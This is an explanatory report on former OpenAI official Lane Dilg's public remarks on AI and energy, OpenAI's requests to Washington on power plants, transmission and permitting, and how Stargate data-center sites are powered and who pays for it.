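# Lane Dilg on energy supply, grid capacity and permitting for AI data centers

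## Who is Lane Dilg, and what has she herself said about AI and energy?

Lane Dilg is an American lawyer and former city official who in 2025 was head of infrastructure policy and partnerships at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The post mattered because the leading AI companies now need gigawatts (GW) of electricity. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, and Fortune (2025) reported that a one-gigawatt data center needs as much power as nearly a million homes. OpenAI cannot bring that much power online without utilities, developers, and the officials who approve power plants and lines. Dilg's job was to deal with the governments and partners who could help.

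Dilg herself has said little publicly about energy, mainly in a handful of answers at an alumni event in 2025, after she had left OpenAI. OpenAI published much more on the subject, including the slogan "infrastructure is destiny", but those documents were in the company's name and are not evidence of what Dilg personally thinks.

### How a data center gets its electricity

A power plant generates electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it to the region that will use it, and substations near the site lower the voltage to a level the buildings can take. Before a large new customer can draw power, the utility or grid operator studies whether existing plants and lines can handle the load and what new equipment the connection would require. This study and approval process is called interconnection, and new power plants go through a version of it too. Permitting is the separate process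 of getting the federal, state and local approvals a developer needs before building. State and local authorities mostly handle permitting for the data center itself because each one has a discrete footprint, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure*. Federal agencies are more involved in permitting the energy equipment. Depending on the plant's type and location, a developer may need a permit from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or the Army Corps of Engineers.

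A company can therefore have land, money and chips and still be waiting for a grid study. One way to avoid the wait is on-site generation, or building power plants at the data center to supply it directly.

Dilg's infrastructure work at OpenAI was part of Stargate, a program to build data centers for the company. President Donald Trump promoted it in January 2025 as a joint venture of OpenAI, the cloud provider Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. That February, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was looking for sites across 16 states and asking for proposals on land, electricity, engineers and architects. By September, the planned sites totaled nearly 7 GW. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven US locations and projected more than 9 GW by 2029, under a $500 billion plan. Only 0.3 GW was running at that point, all in Abilene, Texas.

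About five months before the Stargate announcement, OpenAI's development partner Crusoe applied to build a 360-megawatt (MW) power plant at the Abilene site and received approval six days later, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. The state permit was therefore not the slow step, at least at this site. Crusoe ordered ten gas turbines in December 2024 and 19 more in June 2025, for over a gigawatt of capacity. These were aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted from jet engines, rather than the combined-cycle machines that form the backbone of the US grid.

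Large data centers also cause trouble for grid planners because companies change their plans. OpenAI and Oracle announced a further 600 MW at Abilene in September 2025, and by March 2026 OpenAI had dropped it in favor of sites in other states. Argus Media's *Stargate stall shows ERCOT's planning problem* (2026) used the case to show that the Texas grid faces very large projected loads that may never arrive. A customer who wants a fast connection asks the utility to commit before either of them knows how much power the site will use. Someone in Dilg's position would have had to deal with that problem in negotiations, whatever her own view of it.

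### From city hall to OpenAI

Dilg's early career was in law and government, and the part relevant to energy began in Santa Monica, California. The city council selected her as city attorney on June 27, 2017, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Santa Monica City Council Names New City Attorney, Lane Dilg* (2017). She became interim city manager on April 20, 2020, early in the pandemic, and held that post until late June 2021, when she moved to Washington, D.C., as the Santa Monica Lookout reported. In a farewell that month, *City Manager Lane Dilg’s Leadership Saw Us Through Our Darkest Days*, Himmelrich and McCowan (2021) praised her for taking on "tech giants" as city attorney to protect the city's housing for residents. She had thus spent four years in local government, which now decides where many data centers go.

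Her next job was as a senior advisor in the US Department of Energy's Office of the Under Secretary for Infrastructure, according to *Lane Dilg*, an undated profile on Issuu. She worked on attracting private investment to domestic clean energy supply chains, deploying advanced industrial technologies to move toward a net-zero economy, and matching federal money to local development, particularly in energy communities and disadvantaged communities. She held the job between her time at Santa Monica and OpenAI, but the exact dates are uncertain.

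She seems to have joined OpenAI in about 2023. At the alumni event, the moderator said the company had 440 people when she arrived, and Dilg said she had worked a good deal on health in 2023 and 2024. That fits her first known role, head of strategic partnerships in the Global Affairs team. ASU+GSV Summit's *Lane Dilg*, a conference biography from that period, lists fields ranging from accessibility and agriculture to law and scientific discovery. It mentions energy only as something she had earlier advised the government on. The Issuu profile gives her a slightly different title, leader of Global Government Partnerships.

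By April 2025 she was head of infrastructure policy and partnerships. IEEE PES's *Lane Dilg*, her biography for an energy conference that month, describes her as leading "strategic initiatives within the Stargate Project" to secure American leadership in AI, speed up science and produce economic growth. According to the biography, she had also advised the leadership of the Department of Energy and the National Economic Council, the White House body that coordinates economic policy.

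These biographies differ in how they describe her government work. In the Issuu and ASU+GSV versions it concerned clean energy, and in the Issuu version the aim was net zero. In the Stargate version it concerned "domestic energy infrastructure and supply chains", with no mention of climate. A new administration had taken office in between, and people often fit a biography to its audience. The new wording is therefore weak evidence that Dilg changed her mind, especially since she brought up climate again, unprompted, after she left the company.

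Dilg left her post on an unknown date between April 15 and December 21, 2025. She still held it on April 15 and had left by the 2025 Alumni Forum of Morehead-Cain, a scholarship program at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill that she had attended as a student. Morehead-Cain was already posting talks from that forum on December 21. OpenAI continued to build up the function. Its job advertisement *Infrastructure Policy & Partnerships Specialist* (2025), which appeared on a job site on August 1, offered $280,000 for work in the same field.

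Since leaving, she has advised executives and investors on AI, including its infrastructure and energy systems. At the forum she also mentioned designing a global affairs function for a startup that had not yet announced itself. She was not speaking there for OpenAI, but her clients may well gain if data centers and power plants are built.

### What she has said

Dilg's only known appearance on energy policy while at OpenAI was at the 2025 Energy Policy Forum of the IEEE Power and Energy Society, an association of electrical engineers. On the morning of April 15, she sat on a 75-minute opening panel with speakers from the Department of Energy, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Google and the Permitting Council, the federal body that coordinates reviews of large infrastructure projects. The program lists the speakers but gives no title or summary for the session, and no recording is known.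 Given the speakers, the panel likely discussed power demand and permits, but what Dilg said about them is unknown.

Dilg's recorded statements come from the Morehead-Cain panel, which was about AI in general. She appeared with Thompson Paine, who leads product strategy and operations at Anthropic, a rival AI company. Morehead-Cain published the full transcript.

The moderator first asked both speakers where they stood between optimism and anxiety. Dilg called herself "wildly optimistic" and said this was why she had joined OpenAI. Having worked in government and at the Department of Energy, including on climate, she said, "I believe we need a step change". She thought AI could transform scientific discovery, health and engineering, and that such advances were now necessary as well as welcome.

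This short remark is the closest Dilg comes, in her own words, to a climate case for AI. Her reasoning appears to be that problems like climate change are growing faster than the available tools can handle, that AI could speed up the discovery of better ones, and that society therefore needs AI. She did not say whether the step change would be cheaper clean power, faster science generally, or something else, and she did not name an energy technology that AI had already improved. Her argument is most open to challenge on emissions, because she did not weigh the hoped-for gains against the emissions from running the data centers. She did explain her motive for moving from clean energy policy to an AI company, which she presented as a continuation of the same work.

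She then said that AI systems that do not follow human intentions would be something to fear, though this was "not actually top of my concerns". As a former federal prosecutor, she said, she worried about what people might do with AI. She did not mention electricity or the environment in that answer.

Dilg raised power herself a little later, when an audience member asked who was winning the AI race with China. Paine had earlier described scaling laws, the finding that AI models become more capable as developers give them more computing power and data. Dilg said that, to the extent that progress still depends on scaling, it becomes a question of "how much power can we bring online", and that competition with China is particularly intense there. She described AI development as "converting energy into intelligence", which she said depends on certain components in the supply chain and on "the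 ability to connect data centers to the grid". She said the United States would have to move "very, very fast" on both.

This remark is the closest she came that day to discussing the work she had done at OpenAI, and it is more substantive than her climate remark. She identified two bottlenecks, equipment and interconnection, but did not say which components she had in mind and gave no figures for either country. Abilene offers some support for the interconnection bottleneck. According to Cleanview, the turbines are there because OpenAI saw no other way to build at that scale quickly.

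Her argument also depends on a condition that she stated but did not discuss further, that making models bigger will keep improving them. If developers could get the same results from much less computing, the amount of power a country can add would matter less. Paine had just raised another doubt on the same stage, saying that America had the best models but China might still come out ahead by spreading the technology through its economy faster. That would weaken the case for treating the largest training sites as decisive, but it would not remove the need for power, because wide use of AI also takes a lot of electricity.

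Kori Billingslea, a first-year student, next asked what could reduce the harm from data centers, having read that they use a great deal of water and that nearby communities were starting to suffer. Dilg called it the right question to be asking. She said that "clean, firm power" was essential, and that nuclear fission, fusion and geothermal energy should come online as soon as possible. Firm power is electricity that a plant can supply at any hour, whatever the weather, which suits data centers because their computers run day and night. In the meantime, she said, how companies build and power data centers raised "very real questions for local communities". She mentioned different forms of cooling and pointed to a data center that Microsoft had just announced in Wisconsin, parts of which she thought were in some ways the first of their class. She suggested that people learn how builders' methods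 differ and press for what is possible.

In her most candid remark of the day on the subject, she then said she expected "great tension" between the speed at which the country needs to move and its ability to build in a way that is "healthy and sustainable". This is notable from someone who had recently held that job, because she was conceding that building fast may differ from building well. She did not say which should take priority.

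The technologies Dilg called essential could do little for the data centers under construction in 2025, because new reactors take years to build and no fusion plant was selling electricity. She named no fuel for the "meantime". Gas supplied part of the power at the first Stargate site, but she did not mention gas, wind, solar or batteries at the panel. The student's complaint was about water, which Dilg addressed only in her reference to cooling.

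She also did not mention transmission lines or permitting. She perhaps came closest when asked who sets the rules for AI. She said tension between countries was pushing the United States to move fast, and asked how the country could still get the regulation it needs to keep things safe. But she was talking about AI safety and privacy, and it would be a stretch to apply the remark to environmental review of a power line. In the same answer, she described herself as a community organizer by background and said people's choices about which technology to use matter. She did not say what a company owes a town where it wants to build, or how much influence the town should have.

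## What did OpenAI ask Washington to do about power, transmission and permits?

OpenAI made its energy requests to the federal government in five documents between November 2024 and October 2025. Dilg's name is not on any of them, though at least some date from her time in the infrastructure job.

The slogan "infrastructure is destiny" comes from the earliest of these proposals, OpenAI's infrastructure blueprint of November 13, 2024. OpenAI (2024) opened it by arguing that new technology drives new infrastructure, that capital determines where companies build it, and that these decisions settle which nations lead. Chris Lehane, then the company's vice president of global policy, presented the blueprint that day at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to the CSIS transcript, *Ensuring U.S. Leadership in AI* (2024), he also used the slogan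 and tied it to a contest between "democratic AI" and "autocratic AI".

In 2025 Chan Park, OpenAI's head of US and Canada policy and partnerships, sent a House working group on AI and energy a letter containing the phrase, Nextgov/FCW reported in *Inside OpenAI's wishlist for the House AI-Energy working group* (2025). Park (2025) also ended a response to the Department of Energy with the blueprint's opening paragraph, word for word. By September OpenAI had narrowed the slogan to electricity in the title of a second blueprint, *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), though the text still includes the original line. Lehane (2025), by then chief global affairs officer, centered an October submission to the White House on an "electron gap" with China.

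| Document | Date | Name on it | Dilg's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure blueprint | November 13, 2024 | None; Lehane presented it | At OpenAI, but no record yet of her infrastructure title |
| Letter to House working group | After a March 2025 request | Park | Probably in post |
| Department of Energy response | May 7, 2025 | Park | Probably in post; last confirmed April 15 |
| *Electrons Are Destiny* | September 2025 | None | Unknown |
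| White House submission | October 27, 2025 | Lehane | Unknown |

### Power plants, and who carries the risk

In 2024 OpenAI wanted states to make it easier to build solar arrays and wind farms and to restart idle nuclear reactors. It also suggested drawing on the US Navy, which runs about 100 small reactors on its submarines, to help companies build similar ones on land. Data Center Dynamics noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had invested in Oklo, a reactor company with several data center deals. When someone at the think tank asked Lehane whether the green energy movement would slow AI down, he replied that demand was so large that wind and solar would clearly have to meet part of it, often alongside natural gas.

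Park's House letter listed natural gas first, then nuclear, renewables and geothermal, and described all four as promising long-term sources of "clean, dispatchable baseload capacity". That description doesn't fully fit gas plants, which can be turned up on demand but aren't clean unless they capture their carbon, or wind and solar, which are clean but need storage or other plants behind them to supply firm power. The priority list in the September blueprint then had fusion, geothermal, small reactors, long-duration storage and "light-powered technologies", apparently a name for advanced solar. Wind was no longer on the list, probably more because of the new administration's hostility to wind power than for any engineering reason.

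OpenAI also wanted the government to make these projects cheaper to finance. A power plant takes decades to pay for itself, so developers borrow much of the cost, and lenders charge more when they doubt the plant will earn enough to repay them. If the government signs a contract to buy the output at a set price, the revenue becomes nearly certain and lenders can accept a lower rate. A loan guarantee has a similar effect because the government promises to repay the lender if the borrower cannot. On a hypothetical $1 billion loan, cutting the rate from 8% to 6% would save $20 million in interest in the first year. The risk moves to taxpayers, who lose money if the borrower fails or the power turns out to be worth less than the contract price.

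The taxpayer backing OpenAI sought changed from one document to the next. The 2024 blueprint proposed that the government commit to buying energy. Lehane, speaking the same day, described it as buying "the actual compute", meaning computing capacity. Park's May response asked the government to buy compute and to provide purchase guarantees, low-interest loans and a dedicated loan facility for AI supercomputers. This help would go to "newer entrants", presumably including OpenAI. In September the company wanted loan guarantees so that AI companies could buy American-made chips.

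The case for backing power plants is stronger than for backing chips. If an AI company fails, a power plant with a grid connection can sell its electricity to other customers, while AI chips lose value quickly as newer ones come out.

The September blueprint also called on the government to use the Defense Production Act, which lets it give some orders priority over others, for gas turbines, large transformers and other scarce equipment. AI projects would get this equipment first. Priority would not by itself increase production, so other buyers, including utilities, would wait longer until manufacturers expanded.

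### Transmission

OpenAI's most ambitious request was a National Transmission Highway Act, modeled on the 1956 law behind the interstate highways. Congress would create a program with the authority and money to build power lines, fiber-optic cable and natural gas pipelines. The company blamed "planning, permitting, and payment" for holding back new lines, and thought these three together might be the greatest obstacle to expanding the energy supply for AI.

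A transmission line that crosses three states, for example, may have nobody responsible for proposing it, because grid operators plan mainly for their own regions. Each state's utility commission must then approve its own stretch, and a state in the middle may gain little from power that passes through. Finally, the states have to agree on whose customers will pay. Lehane cited the Cardinal-Hickory Creek line in the Midwest, which took 13 years to complete.

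OpenAI cited estimates that about 700 GW of solar, 400 GW of storage and more than 200 GW of wind were waiting for grid connections. The total exceeds the company's figure for all US capacity, 1,251 GW. New transmission lines would not connect all of it, since developers drop many proposed projects for other reasons.

By October 2025 Lehane was asking for more modest steps. He wanted the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to strengthen cost-sharing for lines between regions. He wanted Congress to expand FERC's "backstop" authority, which lets it approve certain lines that a state has blocked. He also proposed using existing federal loan and grant programs to pay for construction.

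Lehane's letter proposed a quicker way to connect the data centers themselves. Utilities build the grid for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so it has spare capacity for most of the year. A data center that agrees to be a flexible load, cutting its use of grid power when the grid is under strain, could connect before the utility finishes its upgrades. Texas already uses a version of this, called "connect and manage". OpenAI said it was designing systems that could take training runs offline at short notice. This is one of its better proposals, because it uses capacity that already exists and requires something from the company in return. It would work less well for the computers that answer ChatGPT users, who expect a reply at any hour.

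### Permits

*Build AI in America*, Anthropic's July 2025 report, explains more fully than OpenAI did how approvals can delay a project. Besides the usual permits, transmission lines need approval from state utility commissions, and new power plants typically wait four to six years for interconnection. Developers generally need every permit and approval except interconnection before they can start building. Anthropic expected a gigawatt-scale site to take up to two years to build, so a site meant to open in 2028 would need its permits by 2026.

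OpenAI first proposed the AI Economic Zone, an area where state and federal governments would together speed up approvals. A state that subsidized a project could ask for a share of the computing power for its public universities.

In 2025, the Department of Energy asked companies about building on its sites, and Park's reply expressed interest without committing OpenAI to bid. OpenAI would want at least 300 buildable acres and industrial-scale water, and its decision to bid would depend on whether a site offered faster permits for large power plants and quicker access to equipment and the grid. Building on federal land can avoid state and local zoning, as Anthropic pointed out. But the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to review the environmental effects of their decisions, including decisions to lease land, and that review could take years.

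OpenAI's requests on federal land and on NEPA are therefore connected. Park asked for "categorical exclusions", which exempt types of projects that an agency has found to have no significant environmental effect, and for "programmatic" reviews, which cover many similar projects at once. He also asked for fixed deadlines, more staff and AI tools to help process applications. OpenAI endorsed the SPEED Act, a bipartisan House bill to shorten NEPA reviews. Lehane later suggested that agencies cite national security to justify faster or alternative reviews.

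Lehane's October letter also asked for changes under the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, which limit pollution, whereas NEPA only requires agencies to study the harm a project may do. He requested a fast track through New Source Review, the air permit for large new sources of pollution, for projects critical to grid reliability, along with uniform rules for data centers' backup generators. He also wanted states to decide sooner whether federally permitted projects meet state water standards, and he asked for a standard permit for campuses with advanced cooling. Most of these requests concern speed and consistency, but one, "stabilizing" how the government applies its rules on fine particle pollution, is vague enough to cover weaker protection as well.

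Anthropic proposed many of the same measures, including leases on federal land, programmatic NEPA reviews, categorical exclusions, faster transmission and loan guarantees for equipment makers. It estimated that the US AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028, while Lehane had given a similar figure for 2030. The main difference was that Anthropic argued the executive branch could do all this without new powers from Congress. It also went further than OpenAI on interconnection, with options to require utilities to connect certain projects for national security. Since two competitors wanted so many of the same things, most of OpenAI's list is better read as an industry position than as the work of any one official.

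### The target of 100 GW a year

Lehane's central request in October 2025 was a national target of 100 GW of new generating capacity a year. In 2024, he wrote, China added 429 GW and the United States added 51 GW. The target would nearly double the American figure but still be less than a quarter of China's. If China kept to its 2024 pace, the yearly difference would fall from 378 GW to 329 GW, so the target would not close the "electron gap", although Lehane said it would.

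One of the letter's comparisons is also muddled. Lehane wrote that China accounted for more than half of global electricity growth and the United States for "just 51 GW, or 12%". 51 GW is 12% of the 429 GW that China added. It cannot be 12% of the capacity added worldwide, which would then be 425 GW, less than China added alone.

A bigger problem is that gigawatts measure how much plants could produce at a given moment, not how much they produce over a year. Annual output also depends on the capacity factor, the share of its maximum possible output that a plant actually produces. If 100 GW ran for all 8,760 hours of a year, it would generate 876 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 876 billion kilowatt-hours. The same 100 GW would generate about 219 TWh at a capacity factor of 25%, which is typical of solar, and about 806 TWh at 92%, which is typical of American nuclear plants. The government could therefore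 meet the target with either solar or nuclear, but nuclear would supply nearly four times as much electricity. Including batteries would make the total an even poorer guide to annual generation, because they store electricity and do not generate it.

A one-gigawatt data center running constantly would need roughly 4 GW of solar panels plus storage, or 1.1 GW of reactors. Lehane did not say what mix he had in mind. Latitude Media, a trade publication, concluded that a build-out this fast would inevitably be mostly renewables, with some gas.

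This problem affects the comparison with China less than it affects the target, because the two totals count at least roughly similar kinds of capacity. Most of China's additions were solar and wind, and about 30 GW of the American additions were solar, according to federal figures quoted in *One Page Summary of David M. Turk Testimony*.

### How soon each source could deliver

David Turk, a former deputy secretary of energy under President Biden, testified to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on April 9, 2025. The hearing was titled "Converting Energy into Intelligence", a phrase Dilg used at her alumni panel later that year. Like OpenAI, Turk supported faster permits and thought AI data centers should be built in the United States. But he told the committee that solar, wind and storage were the quickest way to power the data centers in the near term.

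His evidence came largely from John Ketchum, chief executive of the power company NextEra, who said construction takes 12 months for a wind project, 15 for storage and 18 for solar. NextEra sells a lot of renewable power, but it also operates 26 GW of gas plants, so it has experience with both. Ketchum's figures cover only construction, and a wind farm that takes a year to build can still wait several years for interconnection. That delay is a good argument for OpenAI's grid requests, whether or not one agrees with its choice of power plants.

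Gas has a different bottleneck, a backlog of turbine orders that faster permits would not shorten. Turk said that manufacturers' backlogs stretched beyond 2029, and Ketchum expected new gas plants to arrive in "2030 or later". Ketchum's company had finished its last gas plant in 2022 for about $785 per kilowatt, and he estimated that the same kind of plant would now cost around $2,400 per kilowatt. A developer can avoid part of the delay by using smaller turbines, as the one at Abilene did.

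Nuclear power is slower still. Andrew Chien, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, said in *Sam Altman's AI empire will devour as much power as New York* (Roytburg, 2025) that, as far as he knew, less than 1 GW of new nuclear power could reach the grid before 2030. He said this didn't match OpenAI's plans, which at the time ran to as much as 17 GW.

Chien may have been slightly too pessimistic. The owners of two closed plants, Palisades in Michigan and Crane in Pennsylvania, are working to restart them with federal loans, and each reactor can produce roughly 0.8 GW. If both return before 2030, their combined output will exceed his figure. That would still be a small fraction of what OpenAI wanted, and few other closed reactors could be restarted. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell, told Roytburg that there was not much spare capacity of any kind in the short term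 and that it was unclear how to expand it.

OpenAI's support for fusion and advanced reactors is therefore a bet on power supply in the 2030s. Its requests about transformers, interconnection and flexible loads were the most useful for the data centers it was planning in 2025.

### What had become policy by December 2026

Congress acted on permits, but slowly. The SPEED Act received 11 Democratic votes in the House on December 18, 2025, but three Democratic senators strongly opposed it, according to Tiber Creek Group (2025), a lobbying firm. A broader bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, passed the Senate by 62 to 33 in November 2026 and the House by 249 to 176 on December 1. Trump signed it two days later, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

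The act covers a good deal of what OpenAI wanted. It limits the length of lawsuits and the length and scope of reviews under NEPA and the Clean Water Act, and it expands federal authority over certain interstate lines (Geman, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*, 2026). It also makes permits harder to revoke, which renewable energy companies had sought, and has provisions to make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. The deadlines for environmental reviews are one year and two years (EconoTimes, *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote*, 2026).

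Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat, told DiGangi (2026) in *BAAJA gives federal regulators 'bigger hammer' to break transmission blocks* that cost-sharing for transmission was "by far probably the most important part". Cost-sharing and federal siting were the two changes Lehane had requested for lines between regions. St. John (2026) reports in *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* that even environmental groups that fought the act called its transmission reforms vital to US climate goals.

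Those groups had serious objections to the rest. House Democratic leaders said the bill "guts" NEPA, undermines tribal sovereignty and eliminates judicial review, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026). Their claim about judicial review goes further than Geman's account, which describes limits on lawsuits. Several tribal groups also remained opposed, despite changes meant to ease their concerns about consultation on historic preservation.

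The executive branch had meanwhile acted on finance and land. The Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future* lists a $26.5 billion loan package for two southern utilities, meant to add more than 16 GW, the loans for Palisades and Crane, and up to $800 million for small reactors. On federal land at its Portsmouth Site in Ohio, the department is working with SoftBank, OpenAI's Stargate partner, and the utility AEP Ohio on 10 GW of new generation. The department is also offering $1.9 billion for transmission upgrades. The list does not include a target of 100 GW a year, AI Economic Zones or federal contracts to buy power for AI projects.

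OpenAI's influence on these policies is hard to establish because it often pushed for things that officials, utilities and other AI companies already wanted. Turk noted that the idea of putting data centers on federal land goes back to an order by President Biden. The energy secretary told FERC to consider faster connections for large customers the week before Lehane wrote to the White House, and Lehane welcomed the news in the letter.

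It is also too early to know how much time the act will save. FERC has to decide which of its new duties to take on first, according to *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?* (McCarthy, 2026). The act mainly changes federal permitting, while state and local governments still decide most zoning for data centers on private land. Anthropic had called zoning "especially onerous" and listed it among the most common reasons energy projects fail.

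## What do host communities get, and who pays for the power?

A town that hosts a data center usually gains construction work, some permanent jobs, and either tax revenue or payments that replace it. Electricity bills may rise or fall, both in the town and hundreds of miles away on the same grid. OpenAI promised in January 2026 that its sites would not raise electricity prices. Wisconsin has tested that promise more thoroughly than most states. Its regulators found a way to charge a data center for the power plants it needs, but they had much less control over who pays for the transmission lines.

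### How a data center changes other people's bills

A utility recovers the cost of its plants and lines by spreading it over the electricity it sells. Suppose it has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center drawing a steady 230 MW would buy about 2 billion more. Assume everyone pays the same rate. If serving the data center adds $100 million a year in equipment costs, the fixed cost falls to about 9.2 cents per kilowatt-hour and other customers save money. If it adds $400 million, the fixed cost rises to about 11.7 cents. If the data center then closes before that equipment is paid off, the fixed cost rises to 14 cents for the remaining customers.

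Some regions also have a capacity market, which pays plant owners to be available when demand peaks. When expected demand grows faster than supply, the price rises for all the capacity the region buys, including capacity from plants that have run for decades. In PJM, the grid region that includes Ohio, the price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26. For a household using 3 kilowatts at the peak, the yearly cost would rise from about $32 to $296 if its supplier passed on the full price. PJM's independent market monitor reran the auction without existing and expected data centers and attributed about $9.3 billion of the auction's $14.7 billion total cost to them.

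However, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found that between 2019 and 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less or fall more, after inflation, in the states where demand grew most. This fits the fixed-cost argument, though low prices also attract large customers, so some of the causation may run the other way. Most of that period also came before gigawatt-scale campuses, when utilities had more spare capacity to sell.

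### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI made its promise on prices in *Stargate Community* (2026), a year after announcing Stargate. Dilg had left by then, so the promise is not evidence of her views. OpenAI committed to "paying our own way on energy" at every site, with a plan for each based on local concerns. Depending on the region, the project might pay for new power plants and storage, or for the extra generation and grid upgrades its load requires.

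OpenAI treated paying its own way as a guarantee that its operations would not raise anyone's electricity prices, but these are different promises. A regulator can check whether a project has paid for a substation, but it is much harder to know what prices would have been without the project, especially in a capacity market, where a data center can pay all its own bills and still raise everyone else's.

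OpenAI's commitment on flexible load was weaker. It said only that it would work with utilities to "develop strategies", without specifying megawatts or hours. A firm commitment would be worth a good deal to other customers, because a utility that can count on a data center to cut its power use doesn't have to build capacity for that part of peak demand.

OpenAI said it would prioritize low-water cooling or closed-loop systems, which recirculate the same water instead of evaporating it. Weldon Hurt, the mayor of Abilene, said the site there would use half as much water in a year as the city uses in a day, or roughly 0.14% of the city's annual use. Oracle similarly says the cooling system at its Michigan site needs only a one-time fill, according to WJR's *Oracle Details Benefits, Resource Plans for Saline Data Center Project* (2026).

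These figures come from the companies and a supportive mayor, but the engineering is plausible, and Epoch AI found that at least six of the seven Stargate sites it tracked have closed-loop systems. However, closed-loop cooling uses more electricity than evaporative cooling. The water saving also applies only to the data center, and some power plants consume water too.

### How four sites get their power

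The table gives Epoch AI's April 2026 capacity estimates for the first three sites and OpenAI's August figure for the fourth.

| Site | Planned size | Main power supply | Who pays for new equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | On-site gas turbines and the grid | The developer pays for the turbines |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | The utility, with 70% from solar, wind and batteries | Data center operators pay for plants; other customers may share the cost of lines |
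| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | The utility's existing plants | The project pays for batteries |
| PORTS-Pike, Ohio | About 8 GW of computing equipment | The existing grid, then new gas plants | The developer pays for grid upgrades and lines |

**Abilene.** On-site generation keeps the cost of the turbines out of the local utility's rates, though the site also draws power from the grid. The chief executive of Crusoe, the developer, put the site's cost at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants, according to Cleanview, compared with $9 billion to $11 billion for a typical data center building without chips. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Crusoe, because the power plants that supply a grid-connected data center are paid for through its electricity bills or those of other customers.

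The on-site plants have not clearly saved time either. Crusoe finished the first two buildings in a year, which Cleanview called the fastest construction it had measured. But power and cooling problems took the site offline for days at a time in its first winter. The third and fourth buildings were due in March 2026 and were still not online in June. Amazon's grid-connected data center for Anthropic in Indiana had already passed 1 GW in March.

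OpenAI's partners in Port Washington are Oracle and the developer Vantage. OpenAI said in January that its developer partners were underwriting "100% of the power infrastructure investment" through a dedicated rate. In May the state's Public Service Commission approved such a rate for the largest data center customers of We Energies, the local utility. We Energies must bill only these customers for the power plants it builds to serve them. One proposed plant would cost more than $1 billion.

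To guard against a data center operator going bankrupt, the commission also required operators with credit ratings below A- to post collateral. Kiefer (2026) estimated in *Oracle Drops Lawsuit Opposing Wisconsin Data Center Credit Rules* that this could cost Oracle over $100 million a year. Oracle was rated BBB, partly because of its heavy borrowing for AI and its business with OpenAI. It sued in June, arguing that other customers did not need this protection. We Energies also opposed the rule, saying that Oracle would have to lose tens of billions of dollars in value before anyone else lost money, according to Wisconsin Watch's *Wisconsin regulators refuse to loosen data center credit rules* (2026). Ratepayer advocates replied that if that happened, the utility's other customers would be left with the debt.

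Oracle, one of OpenAI's partners, had sued to remove the rule, which is the strongest protection for ratepayers at any of the four sites. S&P lowered Oracle's credit rating to BBB- on July 9, and Oracle dropped the suit in August, leaving the rule in effect.

The transmission line is a bigger weakness in the pledge. The American Transmission Company (ATC), which owns the lines in eastern Wisconsin, first proposed a high-voltage line and five substations for more than $1.3 billion. The price had reached $1.7 billion by August, when the commission made ATC start its application over, according to Schulz (2026), *Regulators Force Do-Over For $1.7 Billion Data Center Power Line Plan*. The revised project may be the most expensive in the state's history, according to Schulz (2026), *Reworked Port Washington Transmission Line Could Be Wisconsin’s Costliest Ever*.

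The state cannot make ATC bill the data center's developers for the line. Only FERC, the federal transmission regulator, can change those billing rules, according to Wisconsin Watch's *Wisconsin regulators send ATC back to the drawing board* (2026). Transmission makes up about 10% of We Energies customers' bills, so a project that raised the utility's transmission costs by a fifth would add about 2% to those bills. Wisconsin's commission reduced the risk by setting a minimum transmission charge for data centers, based on their projected use. One commissioner called it a "temporary stopgap measure". The December permitting act also has provisions on charging data centers for grid upgrades.

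ATC's application drew criticism because the company kept changing the design. Commission staff said so many revisions made the application hard for the public to follow, and ratepayer advocates said they could no longer predict the cost. ATC called the changes routine, and an industry association warned that delay would raise costs for customers. Both sides have a point, but it is a problem that ratepayers may have to pay an open-ended price for a design they have no say in.

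DTE Energy is to supply the Saline Township site from its existing plants, and the project will pay for new batteries. OpenAI said this arrangement was designed not to affect other customers' rates, and that the project would pay its share of the grid's fixed costs. That contribution could well lower other customers' bills if DTE has enough spare capacity. Batteries can help at peak hours, but they don't generate power, so the site will use generating capacity that DTE might otherwise have had for future customers. If DTE later has to build more plants, regulators will have to decide whose demand made them necessary.

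The same question came up over a 1 GW Google data center that DTE will serve in Van Buren Township. Attorney General Dana Nessel warned that ratepayers could have to pay infrastructure costs (Allnutt, 2026, *DTE wants approval for Google data center power contracts*). State regulators approved the contracts about three weeks later (Allnutt, 2026, *Michigan regulators OK DTE contracts for Google data center*). DTE now plans to invest $44 billion over five years (Allnutt, 2026, *DTE to sell non-utility business to fund grid upgrades, data center growth*). Some of that money would go into the ordinary grid and some into data center growth, and bills will depend partly on how regulators divide it.

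**PORTS-Pike.** This campus, on and around a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, is far larger than the other three. OpenAI (2026) announced on August 17 that it had secured about 8 GW of computing equipment there. Marcellus Drilling News' *OpenAI Signs 10 GW Ohio Data Center Lease, Utica Gas Wins Big* (2026) reported a 10 GW lease for the whole campus, while Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, reported that the lease covered most of it. OpenAI's figure leaves out cooling and other equipment, which may explain at least part of the difference between the 8 GW and 10 GW figures.

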